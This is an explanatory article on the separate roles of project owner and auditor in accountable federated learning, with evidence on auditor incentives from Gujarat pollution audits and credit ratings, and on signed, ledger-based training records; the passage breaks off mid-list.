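# Project owners and auditors in accountable machine learning: separating the party that specifies a model from the party that checks it

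## What are a project owner and an auditor?

A project owner and an auditor are two roles in developing a machine learning model, a program that learns a task from examples. The project owner prescribes the model, the handling of the data and the training procedure, and the auditor verifies how the training went. The names come from *Towards an Accountable and Reproducible Federated Learning* (2022), by Baracaldo, Anwar and colleagues at IBM Research and the Munich research institute fortiss. The paper is about projects in which several organisations train one model together, but the same division of labour exists wherever an outsider checks a company's account of its own AI development.

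*Accountable Federated Machine Learning for public administration services in Germany*, from fortiss, gives an example in which German cities ask residents for ideas online. Residents send in problems, concerns and suggestions as free text, and someone has to route each text to the right office. A classifier that sorts the texts by subject would speed this up, and several cities together have more examples to train it on than any one of them has. But the texts may contain private information, and the cities have no legal basis for sharing them with each other. So each city trains the model on its own texts and shares only the resulting changes to the model. The project owner prescribes the training for all the cities, and the auditor later verifies that they followed it. A city could not easily check this itself, because it can't see the other cities' texts.

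The cities in the prototype appear to have been simulated. In 2021 the group took 3,903 ideas from a single German city, set aside 391 for testing and divided the rest among three imaginary cities. The 2022 prototype recorded five participants, 703 training texts for one of them and again 391 test texts, which is consistent with dividing the same collection among five participants. The case shows how the roles work on paper and in software, but it gives no evidence of how five real city administrations would behave in them.

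### Training one model on separate data

The technique behind the project is federated learning. As the European Union (2025) explains in its *TechDispatch on Federated Learning*, machine learning originally kept the data and the training in one place, while federated learning takes the training to wherever the data already are. Each data holder that trains locally is a party. The server or organisation that combines the parties' work into one model is the aggregator. The process runs in five steps:

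1. The participants agree on a specification: the type of model, the algorithm each party will run on its own data, and the fusion algorithm with which the aggregator will combine the results. They may also agree on how to clean and format the data beforehand.
2. The aggregator sends each party a query. For a neural network, the query contains the current model and a request to go on training it.
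3. Each party trains the model on its own data, using the prescribed hyperparameters. These are settings that people choose before training starts, such as the learning rate (how far each correction moves the model) and the number of epochs (passes through the data).
4. Each party sends a reply, which for a neural network consists of the new weights, the numbers that determine the model's behaviour.
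5. The aggregator waits for a set time, checks that enough parties have replied, and fuses the replies into a new model.

The aggregator then sends out the new model with the next query, and the cycle repeats for a fixed number of rounds or until the model is accurate enough. In each round, party i uses the local training algorithm L to turn the current model Mₜ and its own data Dᵢ into a reply Rᵢ = L(Mₜ, Dᵢ). The aggregator then uses the fusion algorithm F to compute the next model, Mₜ₊₁ = F(R₁, …, Rₙ). The aggregator receives every Rᵢ but no Dᵢ. This protects the residents' texts, but nobody outside a city can directly observe whether the city trained on the right texts in the right way.

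The prototype's specification set ordinary values for most things: five parties, ten rounds, a wait of at most 600 seconds for replies, a learning rate of 0.1, one epoch per round, and an early stop at 90 per cent accuracy. The choice of fusion algorithm mattered more. The group used Krum, which guards against faulty or malicious replies. In its basic form, Krum keeps the single reply closest to the others and drops the rest, whereas plain averaging would combine all five. Whoever writes the specification therefore influences whose data shape the model.

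Federated learning also runs on millions of phones, usually under one technology company that controls the whole network. The roles of owner and auditor matter more when the parties are organisations with their own interests, such as hospitals, banks or cities. For *Research in Collaborative Learning Does Not Serve Cross-Silo Federated Learning in Practice*, Kuo, Yadav and Smith (2025) interviewed 21 people who work on federated learning between organisations. They found that adoption is still limited and that trust between the organisations is one of the obstacles.

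### The two definitions, and the five roles before them

Baracaldo and colleagues define the project owner as the party that "defines the federation" and prescribes the model, the hyperparameters and any processing of the data before training or of the model after it. The owner also writes predicates to specify what the software should verify. A predicate is a yes-or-no test on the statements that participants log during training, such as whether all parties' replies contributed equally to the model. The auditor can verify how the participants trained the model, but needs evidence from them to do so.

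They say the project owner could be, for example, a consulting firm, the lead organisation of a consortium, or a group of people representing all the parties. The auditor "may be internal or external". They note in a footnote that machine learning projects have many other roles, which they leave aside.

These owners would be involved in the project in different ways. A consulting firm may hold no data, a consortium lead may well be one of the parties, and a group representing all the parties writes rules that its own members must follow. The definitions are based on what an organisation does in the project, so one organisation can hold several roles at once. Under them, a city could prescribe the training, take part in it and audit it.

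A year earlier, in its 2021 analysis of federated learning in government, the group had defined five roles. The later project owner corresponds to only part of one of them.

| Role in 2021 | Duties in 2021 | In the 2022 framework |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier | Owns the training process; prescribes the training parameters, model architecture, protocol, fusion algorithm and data handling; owns the finished model and provides it to others, for instance under licence | The project owner takes over the prescribing, and also sets post-processing and predicates. Owning and licensing the model are no longer part of the definition |
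| Deployer | Controls the use of the finished model, with its risks and benefits | No counterpart |
| Aggregator | Combines the parties' updates as the supplier prescribes | Aggregator, which now also logs what it did |
| Party | Trains locally and supplies updates as the supplier prescribes | Party, which now also logs what it did |
| Auditor | An independent, possibly accredited body that verifies or certifies that the model or its deployment meets technical standards and governance, risk and compliance obligations | An internal or external entity that verifies how the participants trained the model |

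The auditor's role changed more than the owner's. In 2021 the auditor had to be independent and examined the model and its use, whereas in 2022 the auditor may be part of the project and examines the training. This suits a framework whose procedure ends once the model is finished, but neither role covers a city's decision to rely on the classifier, even if it keeps sending complaints about a dangerous crossing to the parks department.

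### Accountable to whom?

Engineers and political scientists mean somewhat different things by accountability. Bovens's *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) defines it as a relationship between an actor and a forum, in which the actor is obliged to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. A forum can be a superior, a court, a parliament or an audit office, and it need not be the body that gave the actor the job. The obligation may be informal or self-imposed, as with a voluntary audit, but Bovens insists on the possibility of consequences, because without it the actor is merely supplying information. Similarly, a city that published every setting it used would be transparent, but it would not be accountable unless some particular body examined them.

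In the classifier project, the parties and the aggregator are actors because they have to show that they followed the specification. The owner is also an actor, because Baracaldo and colleagues want evidence that the specification was sound as well as that each step followed it, and only the owner can answer for the specification's soundness. The auditor does the forum's questioning and judging, but someone else will often have to impose consequences. Bovens allows for this, noting that ombudsmen and many audit chambers can expose mismanagement but usually cannot enforce a remedy, which they leave to parliament. Similarly, if an auditor finds that one city used the wrong learning rate, the owner or the other cities would have to decide whether to repeat the training or exclude that city.

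Baracaldo and colleagues define accountability in terms of logged statements, or claims. Claims must be verifiable, impossible for their makers to deny, auditable by a third party, and stored so that tampering would probably be detected. They give a forum good evidence, but the participants still need contracts or a law to oblige anyone to answer questions or bear consequences.

### Inside or outside, process or product

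The word "audit" comes from the Latin for a hearing. *Auditing of AI* (Mökander, 2023) describes how Roman officials examined accounts given aloud, and how auditors only later turned to written records. Today the term covers several activities that differ in who carries them out and what is examined.

*Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes internal from external audits by whether the auditor belongs to the organisation being audited. In an internal audit, a dedicated team of employees examines a product before launch, with access to training data and intermediate versions of the model. External auditors usually arrive after launch and can often only send the model inputs and study its outputs. However, *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) reports that outsiders do not regard internal audits as independent, partly because companies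 rarely publish the results. External auditors can also get better access if a company chooses to open its records to them or the law requires it to.

Baracaldo and colleagues use "internal" and "external" a little differently. For them, an audit is internal when the actor who made a claim also checks it, and external when the checker is a third party that had no direct part in designing or operating the system. The difference matters when several organisations are involved. One city's audit office is an insider for that city's training but an outsider for everyone else's, so calling a federation's auditor "internal" is not very informative unless the writer also says what the auditor is internal to.

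Under a standard from the engineering body IEEE, which Raji and colleagues cite, an auditor independently checks whether a piece of software and the process used to build it follow the applicable rules, including specifications and procedures. Testing the product means giving the finished classifier the 391 texts it has never seen and counting how many it sorts correctly. A well-known external audit of facial analysis systems worked this way and found much higher error rates for darker-skinned women than for lighter-skinned men. Auditing the training means checking whether every city used the prescribed learning rate, whether its texts came from the agreed database, and whether the aggregator combined the replies it actually received.

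A project can pass either check and fail the other. The classifier might sort texts very well even though one city trained it on letters it had no right to use. Or all five cities might follow a poor specification exactly and produce a poor classifier. An audit of the training also requires more cooperation than a test of the model, because it depends on records that only the participants can supply. Outsiders can often test a model without its provider's consent, as Verma and colleagues point out.

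The labels for this second activity vary. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) uses "process audits" for any scrutiny of how developers make a model. Mökander uses "process-oriented audits" more broadly, for examinations of a provider's governance and quality management, of which a single training run would be a small part. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) is more exact. It distinguishes verification, which confirms whether a specific claim is true, such as a figure for the computing power a company used in training, from evaluation, which measures or characterises a system or the organisation behind it. By these definitions, the auditor in the 2022 framework mainly does verification.

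### When one company does all the training

Most well-known AI models are each built by a single company, which writes the specification, holds the data and runs the training on computers it controls. The company acts as the project owner, the aggregator and all the parties that would be separate in a federation, so the auditor is the only role that somebody else can fill.

Brundage and colleagues propose that third parties with deep access to non-public information verify the safety and security claims of the developers of the most capable systems, and evaluate those developers' systems and practices against relevant standards. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) describes a narrower arrangement, in which a company writes a safety framework and an outside reviewer checks whether the company follows it. The framework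 sets out how the company will keep catastrophic risks at an acceptable level. Twelve companies had published such frameworks by May 2025, and two of them, Anthropic and G42, had committed to commissioning a review.

The 2022 definitions fit safety frameworks only loosely, because a safety framework covers much more than a training run. The structure still applies, including the distinction between following a prescription and having a good one. Homewood and colleagues treat whether a framework is adequate as a matter for a separate review. In federated learning, an auditor can compare the aggregator's log of what it sent with a party's log of what it received. This advantage does not carry over to a company that trains alone, because the company keeps both logs itself.

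## Why should the party that specifies a model not also check it?

There are three arguments against letting a project owner audit its own project: the owner gains from a favourable result, people overlook faults in their own designs, and outsiders cannot tell an honest self-report from a dishonest one. It helps to consider these separately, because a remedy for one may do nothing about the others. The 2022 definitions do allow an owner to audit its own project, and doing so has some advantages, since the owner wrote the specification, knows what each setting is for, and would not charge a fee.

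Suppose a consulting firm specified the cities' text classifier and hopes to sell the same design elsewhere. If its own audit finds that one city trained on the wrong texts, the firm has to repeat the training or explain the delay to its clients. It can avoid this without lying, by checking suspicious records less closely. AI companies face the same temptation when they test their own models. In a keynote reported in Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations*, Rumman Chowdhury, the head of Humane Intelligence, warned that evaluations can be biased when "companies write their own tests and they grade themselves".

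An owner with nothing to gain still has blind spots, because a designer tends to check a design with the assumptions that went into it. An owner might tell the cities to delete every text shorter than five words as noise, forgetting that a useful report like "street lamp broken again" has only four. When it later audits the training, it will confirm that every city deleted the short texts and see nothing wrong. Someone who did not write the rule is more likely to question it. In *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems*, Lam, Davidovic and colleagues (2024) extend this worry to outside auditors, suggesting that those who run their own tests on a system may lack the critical distance to judge how rigorous the tests were. They prefer that the company does the testing and the auditor examines how well it was done.

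Even an honest owner who sees every fault needs a separate auditor to convince outsiders, because a dishonest owner could make all the same claims. If 80 out of 100 project owners followed their specifications, but all 100 audit themselves and report full compliance, someone who reads one of the reports should still think it has an 80 per cent chance of being true, just as they would have without it. If separate auditors instead catch 15 of the 20 offenders and pass everyone else, 80 of the 85 owners who pass deserve it, so a pass is right 94 per cent of the time. In general, if s is the share of owners who complied and d is the share of offenders whom the auditors catch, the share of deserved passes is s / (s + (1 − s)(1 − d)). Honest owners have the most to gain from a higher d, since it makes their passes more believable.

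### Two keys and three tiers

Long before computers, bookkeepers had a rule that no single clerk should order goods, record their arrival and approve the payment, because that clerk could pay for goods that never came. Accountants call this separation of duties. David Clark and David Wilson applied it to computer security in *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies* (1987). They pointed out that armies mostly want to keep information secret, whereas businesses mostly want to prevent fraud and error in their records. Their basic rule was that a person who may create or certify a procedure for changing the records may not also run it on the real ones.

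Requiring a second person protects against accidents as well as theft. In 1975, the computer scientists Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder listed "separation of privilege" among eight principles for protecting information. They credited Roger Needham with the observation that a lock with two keys is more robust than a lock with one. No single accident, deception or breach of trust is enough to open a two-key lock. Protection against accidents matters here because an owner can misread its own specification without meaning to.

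Clark and Wilson accepted that collusion defeats their rule of separating duties. They suggested assigning people to steps at random, so that conspirators could work together only by chance.

Jean Tirole's *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (1986) made collusion the centre of an economic theory. In his model, a principal employs an agent and a supervisor, who sometimes obtains evidence of how productive the agent is. The supervisor can hide this evidence but cannot forge it. If the evidence would cost the agent money, the agent will offer the supervisor a share of that money to hide it. The principal can, at some expense, outbid the agent by rewarding the supervisor for reporting damaging evidence, or rewrite the agent's contract so that less depends on the supervisor's report. In the classifier project, the city councils would be the principal, the project owner the agent and the auditor the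 supervisor.

*Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency* (Bac and Kucuksenel, 2006) adds another form of collusion, in which the agent pays the supervisor to stop monitoring. This may be the more realistic danger for an audit, because an auditor who checks two cities' logs, finds them in order and skips the other three has written nothing false that anyone could later hold against it.

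### When does honesty pay?

A small model shows what separation has to achieve. Let b be what an auditor gains by passing a project that should have failed. Someone discovers the false pass with probability p, and the auditor then loses L. The auditor keeps b in either case, so a false pass is worth b − pL on average. Honesty pays at least as well when

pL ≥ b, or equivalently p ≥ b/L.

If an auditor gains 200,000 euros (b) from a false pass and loses 1,000,000 euros (L) if it is discovered, the chance of discovery (p) must be at least 200,000/1,000,000, or 20 per cent, to make the false pass unprofitable. If the chance is only 10 per cent, the auditor gains 100,000 euros on average from each false pass. There are three ways to close this gap, and they can be combined.

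| Arrangement | b (euros) | p | L (euros) | Expected loss pL (euros) | Average gain from a false pass (euros) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 200,000 | 10% | 1,000,000 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Check the auditor twice as often | 200,000 | 20% | 1,000,000 | 200,000 | 0 |
| Double the penalty | 200,000 | 10% | 2,000,000 | 200,000 | 0 |
| Halve the reward | 100,000 | 10% | 1,000,000 | 100,000 | 0 |

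The table leaves out separating the roles because separation alone changes none of the three numbers. Suppose the auditor in the first row is an employee of the project owner, who can expect 200,000 euros in bonuses and promotions for a pass. The owner replaces her with an outside firm that it chooses and pays. A pass is worth as much to the owner as before, so it can offer the firm the same 200,000 euros in future contracts. Nobody new re-examines the result, so p is still 10 per cent. The firm will lose 1,000,000 euros only if a client, court or regulator makes it pay, and the owner has not arranged for that either. The firm can therefore still expect to gain more from a false pass than it loses.

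An outside firm has a reputation to lose, but whether this makes L larger depends on who its customers are. A reputation for accuracy brings in work if the people who rely on audits choose the auditor, but if the people under audit choose, a reputation for leniency may bring in more.

A job offer or the prospect of repeat work can reward an evaluator just as a fee can. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, criticises a standard for independent evaluators of AI because it overlooks pending job offers and cannot deal with an evaluator's hope of being invited back. In his invented example, a company offers its evaluator a job at four times his salary during the evaluation. Small organisations are especially exposed, and Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* points out that many assessors are small enough to become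 financially dependent on the companies whose products they assess.

Most of the usual safeguards change one of the three numbers. Lam and colleagues list several, including a ban on selling other services to the audited company, legal liability for false assurance, and selection of auditors by the government. Bans on selling other services, which the United States tightened after the Enron scandal, reduce b but leave the audit fee in place. Liability raises L. Government selection prevents the owner from promising the auditor next year's contract. Lam and colleagues count an auditor as independent even if the audited company pays, as long as the safeguards are rigorous, and note that this arrangement is normal in financial auditing.

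The model covers only the argument from interest. An auditor who hasn't noticed a fault is not weighing b against pL, and no penalty will make the fault visible. A separate auditor can help with blind spots even if the owner pays, because a different person reads the specification. A consultant hired by the project can therefore be very useful when the main risk is honest error, but may help very little when the owner badly wants a pass.

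### The pollution audits in Gujarat

The best evidence on whether changing these numbers changes what auditors report comes from factories in Gujarat, a state in western India. In 1996 the state's High Court ordered plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor, who visited three times a year, measured water and air pollutants, and sent a report to the plant and the state's pollution regulator.

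The court had considered conflicts of interest. Auditors needed a certificate and had to renew it every two years, no audit firm could serve the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could withdraw the certificate of an auditor who filed false reports. But almost nobody checked the reports. Plants told researchers they paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, although a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type, cost roughly 40,000. Many auditors could not have been taking all the measurements they reported.

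Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, persuaded the regulator to try something else. Their sample was all 473 plants in two industrial regions, Ahmedabad and Surat, that had to submit this kind of audit. They chose 233 at random for a new system and left the other 240 under the old one for two years, 2009 and 2010. The new system made four changes:

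1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
2. A central pool of money paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the measurements and a small profit.
3. Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20 per cent of the auditors' readings. They came unannounced, usually within a couple of weeks, and measured the same pollutants in the same places. The researchers called these visits back-checks.
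4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also made surprise back-checks at a sample of plants under the old system, so the researchers could compare auditors' reports with what was coming out of the pipes and chimneys in both groups.

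Under the old system, the reports were badly wrong. Auditors reported that about 84 per cent of readings met the legal limits, but in the back-checks only about 56 per cent did. Readings falsely reported as compliant made up 29 per cent of the total, which implies that about a third of the readings auditors reported as legal were over the limit. The pattern for airborne particles is especially hard to explain as honest error. Auditors placed 73 per cent of plants between three quarters of the limit and the limit itself, where the back-checks found only 19 per cent. They reported 7 per cent of plants over the limit, compared with 59 per cent in the back-checks.

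The new system reduced false reports of compliance by about 80 per cent, from 29 per cent of readings to roughly 5. But for airborne particles, auditors in the new system still reported 39 per cent of plants in the band just under the limit, compared with 14 per cent in the back-checks.

Some audit firms worked in both groups at once, nine in the first year and fifteen in the second, so the researchers could test whether the new system merely attracted more honest auditors. The same firms were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant at plants under the new system than at plants under the old one. This result bears on an older argument by Max Bazerman and others that auditors who are deeply involved in their clients' interests find it psychologically impossible to stay impartial. These firms reported differently when the terms of the job changed, although random assignment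 may also have loosened the personal ties that Bazerman had in mind.

Plants under the new system also polluted less. About six months after the last audit visit, a separate survey found that their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than that of plants under the old system. The reduction came almost entirely from the dirtiest plants and was mostly in water pollution; the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. Capping a few extreme readings at plants under the old system lowers the estimated average effect to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations, though Duflo and colleagues give reasons to think those readings were real.

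The share of readings within the legal limits hardly rose, probably because of how the regulator enforced them. It threatened closure or cut off the electricity in fewer than 10 per cent of cases when its own inspectors found a reading less than one and a half times the limit, but in more than 70 per cent when the reading was more than ten times the limit. Truthful audits therefore frightened the worst polluters but gave moderate ones little reason to change.

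Random assignment and central payment lower b in the model because they cut most of the link between a favourable report and the auditor's income. Back-checks raise p. The accuracy bonus and a well-paid place in the scheme both give an auditor something to lose from a false reading. The back-check rate and the figure in the worked example are both 20 per cent by coincidence, since an auditor in Gujarat did not face a fixed penalty for one wrong reading.

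Because the researchers introduced the changes as a package, the experiment can't show how much each contributed. Weaker evidence suggests that the bonus had its own effect. When it began in the second year, the pollution that auditors reported under the new system rose by about a quarter of a standard deviation relative to the old system. Duflo and colleagues also argue that the parts depend on one another. Without back-checks, an auditor could take the higher fee and keep inventing numbers. Even with back-checks, an auditor who wasn't randomly assigned could still win customers by being lenient. This seems right, and it means that a reformer who adopts only the cheapest part should not expect the result seen in Gujarat.

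### Who pays for credit ratings

Credit ratings come closer to a test of b alone. A rating agency judges how likely a company is to repay its bonds, and investors demand less interest on bonds with better ratings. Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P), the two big American agencies, originally charged the investors who used the ratings. In 1970, Moody's began charging the companies that issued the bonds, and S&P did the same in July 1974. For four years, both agencies rated the same bonds while only Moody's took money from the issuers.

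*Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) compares Moody's and S&P's ratings of the same corporate bonds, issued between 1971 and 1978. Moody's gave the higher ratings until July 1974, when S&P switched to charging issuers. S&P's ratings then rose until they matched Moody's. A general improvement in bond safety can't explain the rise, because it is measured against Moody's ratings of the same bonds. The average rise was about a fifth of a rating category, which lowered the interest on a bond by about 0.1 percentage points and saved its issuer about $51,000 a year at 1974 prices. S&P raised its ratings only for bonds where it had more to gain from pleasing the issuer, such as those likely to bring in higher fees.

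Favouritism could explain this, but so could better information. Bonsall (2014), in *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties*, argues that issuers tell an agency more when they have a contract with it. If some of that private information is good news, ratings should become both higher and more accurate. He found that ratings from issuer-paid agencies became better and earlier predictors of default relative to those from investor-paid agencies, and that their more optimistic ratings were followed by higher issuer profits.

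The two findings are compatible. Payment may have bought the issuers some goodwill while also giving the agencies better information, and higher average ratings do not prove that each rating was less accurate. There is little such ambiguity in Gujarat, because the back-checks showed what the right answer was. Bonsall's result is useful for designing audits because the benefit came from access to information, and a contract with the audited company is only one way to get that access. A law, or an agreement signed before training starts, could oblige an owner to open its records to an auditor whom somebody else selects and pays.

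### From factory chimneys to training runs

Most current plans for auditing AI companies resemble Gujarat's old system more than its new one. Several American frameworks rely on independent verification organisations, private bodies that would certify AI developers. LawAI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* points out that developers would typically choose and pay their certifiers. Connecticut has gone furthest, with a pilot in which a state department may approve up to five such organisations. Approval makes it harder for incompetent auditors to enter the market, but Gujarat also certified its auditors under the old system, and they still had an incentive to please the companies that paid them.

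The market design could carry over with little change. A regulator that approves auditors can also assign them, collect a fixed fee from every developer into a common fund, and pay a second body to repeat a sample of the audits. LawAI prefers mandatory insurance instead. An insurer that has to pay for the damage loses money when an unsafe system passes its audit, so an insurer relying on the audit would have a financial reason to want it to be accurate.

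A practical obstacle to assigning AI auditors by lot is that there are only a handful of leading developers and few organisations with the skill to audit them. Gujarat had 473 plants and between 34 and 42 audit firms in each year of the experiment, so an auditor could not count on meeting a particular plant again. An AI auditor may well expect to draw the same company again in a year or two, and may not want to antagonise it. Auditors also need time to learn how a developer's systems work. Duflo and colleagues foresaw this problem for complicated businesses and suggested assigning auditors for longer than a year, which would reduce the time spent learning but give the two sides more time to become friendly.

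The larger difference is in what an auditor measures. Back-checks worked because a second team could go to the same chimney ten days later, use the same method and compare its reading with the auditor's. If the auditor's readings were repeatedly far from the second team's, and always in the plant's favour, the auditor had to explain why.

Some statements about a model can be checked by repeating a test. Anyone who has the cities' finished classifier and the 391 test texts can recount the correct answers and should get the same total. But whether a company has adequate safeguards against misuse is a judgement, and two honest auditors may disagree about it, so a different second opinion does not show that the first was false. The chance p that someone discovers a false pass can therefore be close to zero even if a second auditor reviews every case, because there is no agreed answer to compare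 with.

The methods for auditing AI are also changing. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* describes systems evolving faster than the techniques for evaluating them. The Gujarat auditors used standard procedures to measure familiar pollutants against fixed limits, but an AI auditor may have to defend a test that did not exist a year ago, and a developer who dislikes the result can blame the test.

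The Gujarat result therefore applies best to the narrow kind of audit in the 2022 framework, where the auditor checks whether the participants followed a specification, and less well to judgements about whether an AI system is safe. Even for the narrow audit, the comparison is imperfect because Gujarat's auditors could take their own samples, while an auditor of a training run usually has to work from records that the participants made.

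### The case for letting the owner check

Separation has drawbacks, and the loss of knowledge is probably the most serious. The people who specified a model know which settings were difficult to get right and where the data are weak. An outsider has to learn this from documents and interviews, and may spend weeks on things the owner could have explained in an afternoon. NTIA, the US government's telecommunications agency, accepts in *Independent Evaluations* that internal evaluations are currently more mature and robust than independent ones. O'Brien, Chan and colleagues, who compare governments, AI companies and third parties as developers of evaluations, also treat information and skill as a central difficulty, alongside conflicts of interest.

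Outside checking may also make engineers less candid. If they expect an outsider to read their notes, they may write fewer of them or word them more carefully, and NTIA acknowledges that pressure to open up to external scrutiny can work against rigorous self-examination. This is a reason to be careful about who sees what, but it would also be a reason against almost any outside audit, including the financial audits that companies have long tolerated.

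The expense of an audit matters more for small projects than for large ones. In Gujarat the flat fee was nearly twice what plants had been paying, and the back-checks cost extra. Duflo and colleagues estimated the added cost to plants, auditors and the regulator at about $1,300 per plant, against benefits of $7,300 from lower pollution, and called these figures far from definitive. A group of cities that wants to sort residents' suggestions has no comparable harm to prevent. If the worst outcome is that a street lamp complaint goes to the parks department, a full outside audit may well cost more than the mistakes it prevents.

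How late a mistake is found depends partly on when the auditor arrives. An owner who watches the training can notice a wrong learning rate after the first round and stop, while an auditor who arrives after the tenth round finds it when the only remedy is to start again. If the company is in a hurry to release the model, everyone also has a reason to play down a late finding.

These are good reasons for the owner to check its own work early and thoroughly, but not very good reasons for its check to be the only one. Lam and colleagues prefer to have an outside auditor judge the company's own tests, which keeps the insiders' knowledge and costs less than repeating everything. But the auditor then depends on evidence that the company selected, and Lam and colleagues concede that direct testing by the auditor may protect better against rubber-stamping.

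The remaining objection is that an owner may take less care when it knows that someone else will check. A project manager who would have read the logs line by line might skim them, assuming the auditor will find anything important, while the auditor may assume that the owner has already looked. Lam and colleagues describe a related problem, which the accounting scholar Michael Power called the "regress of mistrust". When nobody can see how an audit was done, responsibility moves from the audited organisation to the auditor, who then needs an auditor too. The back-checks in Gujarat were one more step in this regress, and Duflo and colleagues admit that over a longer period the back-checkers might have started colluding with the auditors.

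The law can make the problem worse. In Connecticut's pilot, certification would help a company defend itself in a lawsuit, though it would not shield the company completely. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly built system of outside assessment could "do more to protect AI companies than people". Once certified, a company with this legal protection has less reason to keep looking for faults.

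Evidence from Gujarat suggests that outside checks need not make owners careless. Among the plants with more accurate auditors, the worst polluters became cleaner. They still had to answer for their own pollution, and an accurate report made it more likely that the regulator would cut off their electricity.

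## What must the project owner put on record, and how is it checked?

Baracaldo and colleagues make record-keeping part of federated training because an auditor has to rely on the participants' records. The project owner files a specification, each participant signs claims about what it did, and software compares the claims with the specification and with each other.

### The eight items of the specification

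In the formal version of the framework, the specification is a list of eight items. The prototype for the German cities had values for most of them.

| Item | What it settles | Value in the prototype |
|---|---|---|
| Preprocessing routine | How each party cleans and formats its data | A program called CivitasKerasDataHandler |
| Local training routine (L) | How each party trains on its own data | Training of a convolutional neural network, a common type of model |
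| Fusion algorithm (F) | How the aggregator combines the replies | Krum |
| Hash function (H) | How the software computes short fingerprints of data and models | The published examples give its results but not its name |
| Number of rounds (K) | When training ends at the latest | 10 |
| Number of parties (n) | Who takes part | 5 |
| Local hyperparameters | Settings for each party's training | Learning rate 0.1, one epoch per round |
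| Global hyperparameters | Settings for the aggregator | Wait at most 600 seconds for replies; stop early at 90 per cent accuracy |

Each item has to be exact enough for a program to compare it with what a participant did. A program can check "use a learning rate of 0.1", but the owner has to break "prepare the data adequately" down into things a program can test, such as the order of the columns. In a medical example from Baracaldo and colleagues, the first column holds patients' ages at one hospital and their weights at another, so the shared model may treat a weight of 70 kilograms as an age of 70 years, which could be dangerous.

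An owner can also specify too much. The cities probably store their residents' texts in different ways, and each may need its own steps to convert them to a common format. If the owner demands identical preprocessing code from everyone, a city that adapted the code sensibly will fail the check. It is safer to prescribe the common format and have each city log the steps it took to reach it.

Baracaldo and colleagues expect the owner to prescribe any post-processing, such as a correction for bias after training, and they check this step against the owner's specification. But the eight-item list omits post-processing, so an owner who followed it literally would leave the auditor with nothing to check that step against. The list also has no separate item for the model's starting weights or for the random numbers that determine the order of the examples, and an auditor would need both to re-run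 the training.

### Hashes, signatures and the ledger

A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length. The same file always gives the same string, changing one letter gives a completely different string, and in practice nobody can construct another file with the same hash. In the prototype, party 0, a city, logged a hash of its 703 training texts. If the city later shows an auditor 703 texts with a different hash, they are not the texts it originally hashed. The auditor can make this comparison only if the city opens its data to someone, but until then the hash reveals nothing readable about the residents' letters.

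Sorting the same 703 texts by date instead of by author would change the file's hash, and so would deleting one text at a resident's request. A city that wants to be able to prove what it trained on therefore has to keep an exact copy, and it should find out beforehand whether data protection law allows this.

Digital signatures tie a claim to whoever made it. Each participant generates a pair of keys, which are very long numbers. It signs with the private key, which it keeps secret, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. According to *Digital Signatures*, published by the US standards institute NIST, a valid signature assures the reader that the claimed signer signed the information and that nobody has modified it since. The reader can also show the signature to a third party as evidence. NIST's *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* calls this non-repudiation, because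 the signer can't easily disown the signature. In August 2024 the US government approved two signature standards designed to resist attacks by future quantum computers, which matters because training records may have to last for many years.

A signature does not stop anyone from losing or replacing a document, which is why the framework puts the signed claims in an append-only ledger. Participants can add entries to such a ledger but cannot change old ones without leaving traces. The usual method is to chain the entries together with hashes. If eₖ is the k-th entry, the software computes

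hₖ = H(hₖ₋₁, eₖ),

so that every hash depends on all the entries before it. Someone who changes the learning rate in entry 12 also changes h₁₂ and every later hash, and anyone who kept a copy of the latest hash will notice.

This protection depends on who holds the copies. The prototype uses the permissioned blockchain described in *Hyperledger Fabric* (Androulaki, Barger and colleagues, 2018), a ledger that known members run on several computers. If one company controlled all the computers, it could drop an awkward claim and recompute the chain, although it still could not forge a city's signature. *Towards Verifiable Federated Unlearning* (2025), on removing the influence of particular data from a trained model, suggests that one or two of the larger parties run the ledger jointly with the service provider, while the other parties check the entries without having to run anything. A similar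 arrangement would suit the cities, provided that the parties running the ledger don't all have the same interest in hiding something.

### From set-up to post-processing

The participants and the auditor interact through two programs. The owner enters the specification in the Admin Service, and the Accountability Service stores the claims and evaluates the predicates. The participants then make their claims in the following order.

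1. **Set-up.** The participants generate their keys and register the public ones with the Accountability Service. The Admin Service signs and logs the owner's specification and sends it to the aggregator and the parties. The aggregator and each party then sign and log the specification that they actually loaded.
2. **Preprocessing.** Each party logs a hash of its original data and a statement of where the data came from. It then runs the preprocessing and logs the routine it used, along with a hash of the result. If the aggregator holds test data, it makes similar claims about them.
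3. **Training.** In every round, the aggregator logs the query it is about to send to each party. Each party logs the query it received, trains, and logs the training routine, the hyperparameters, the hash of its data and its reply. The aggregator waits for enough replies, fuses them, and logs the current model, the parties that replied and the replies it used. If too few parties reply, it logs that and stops.
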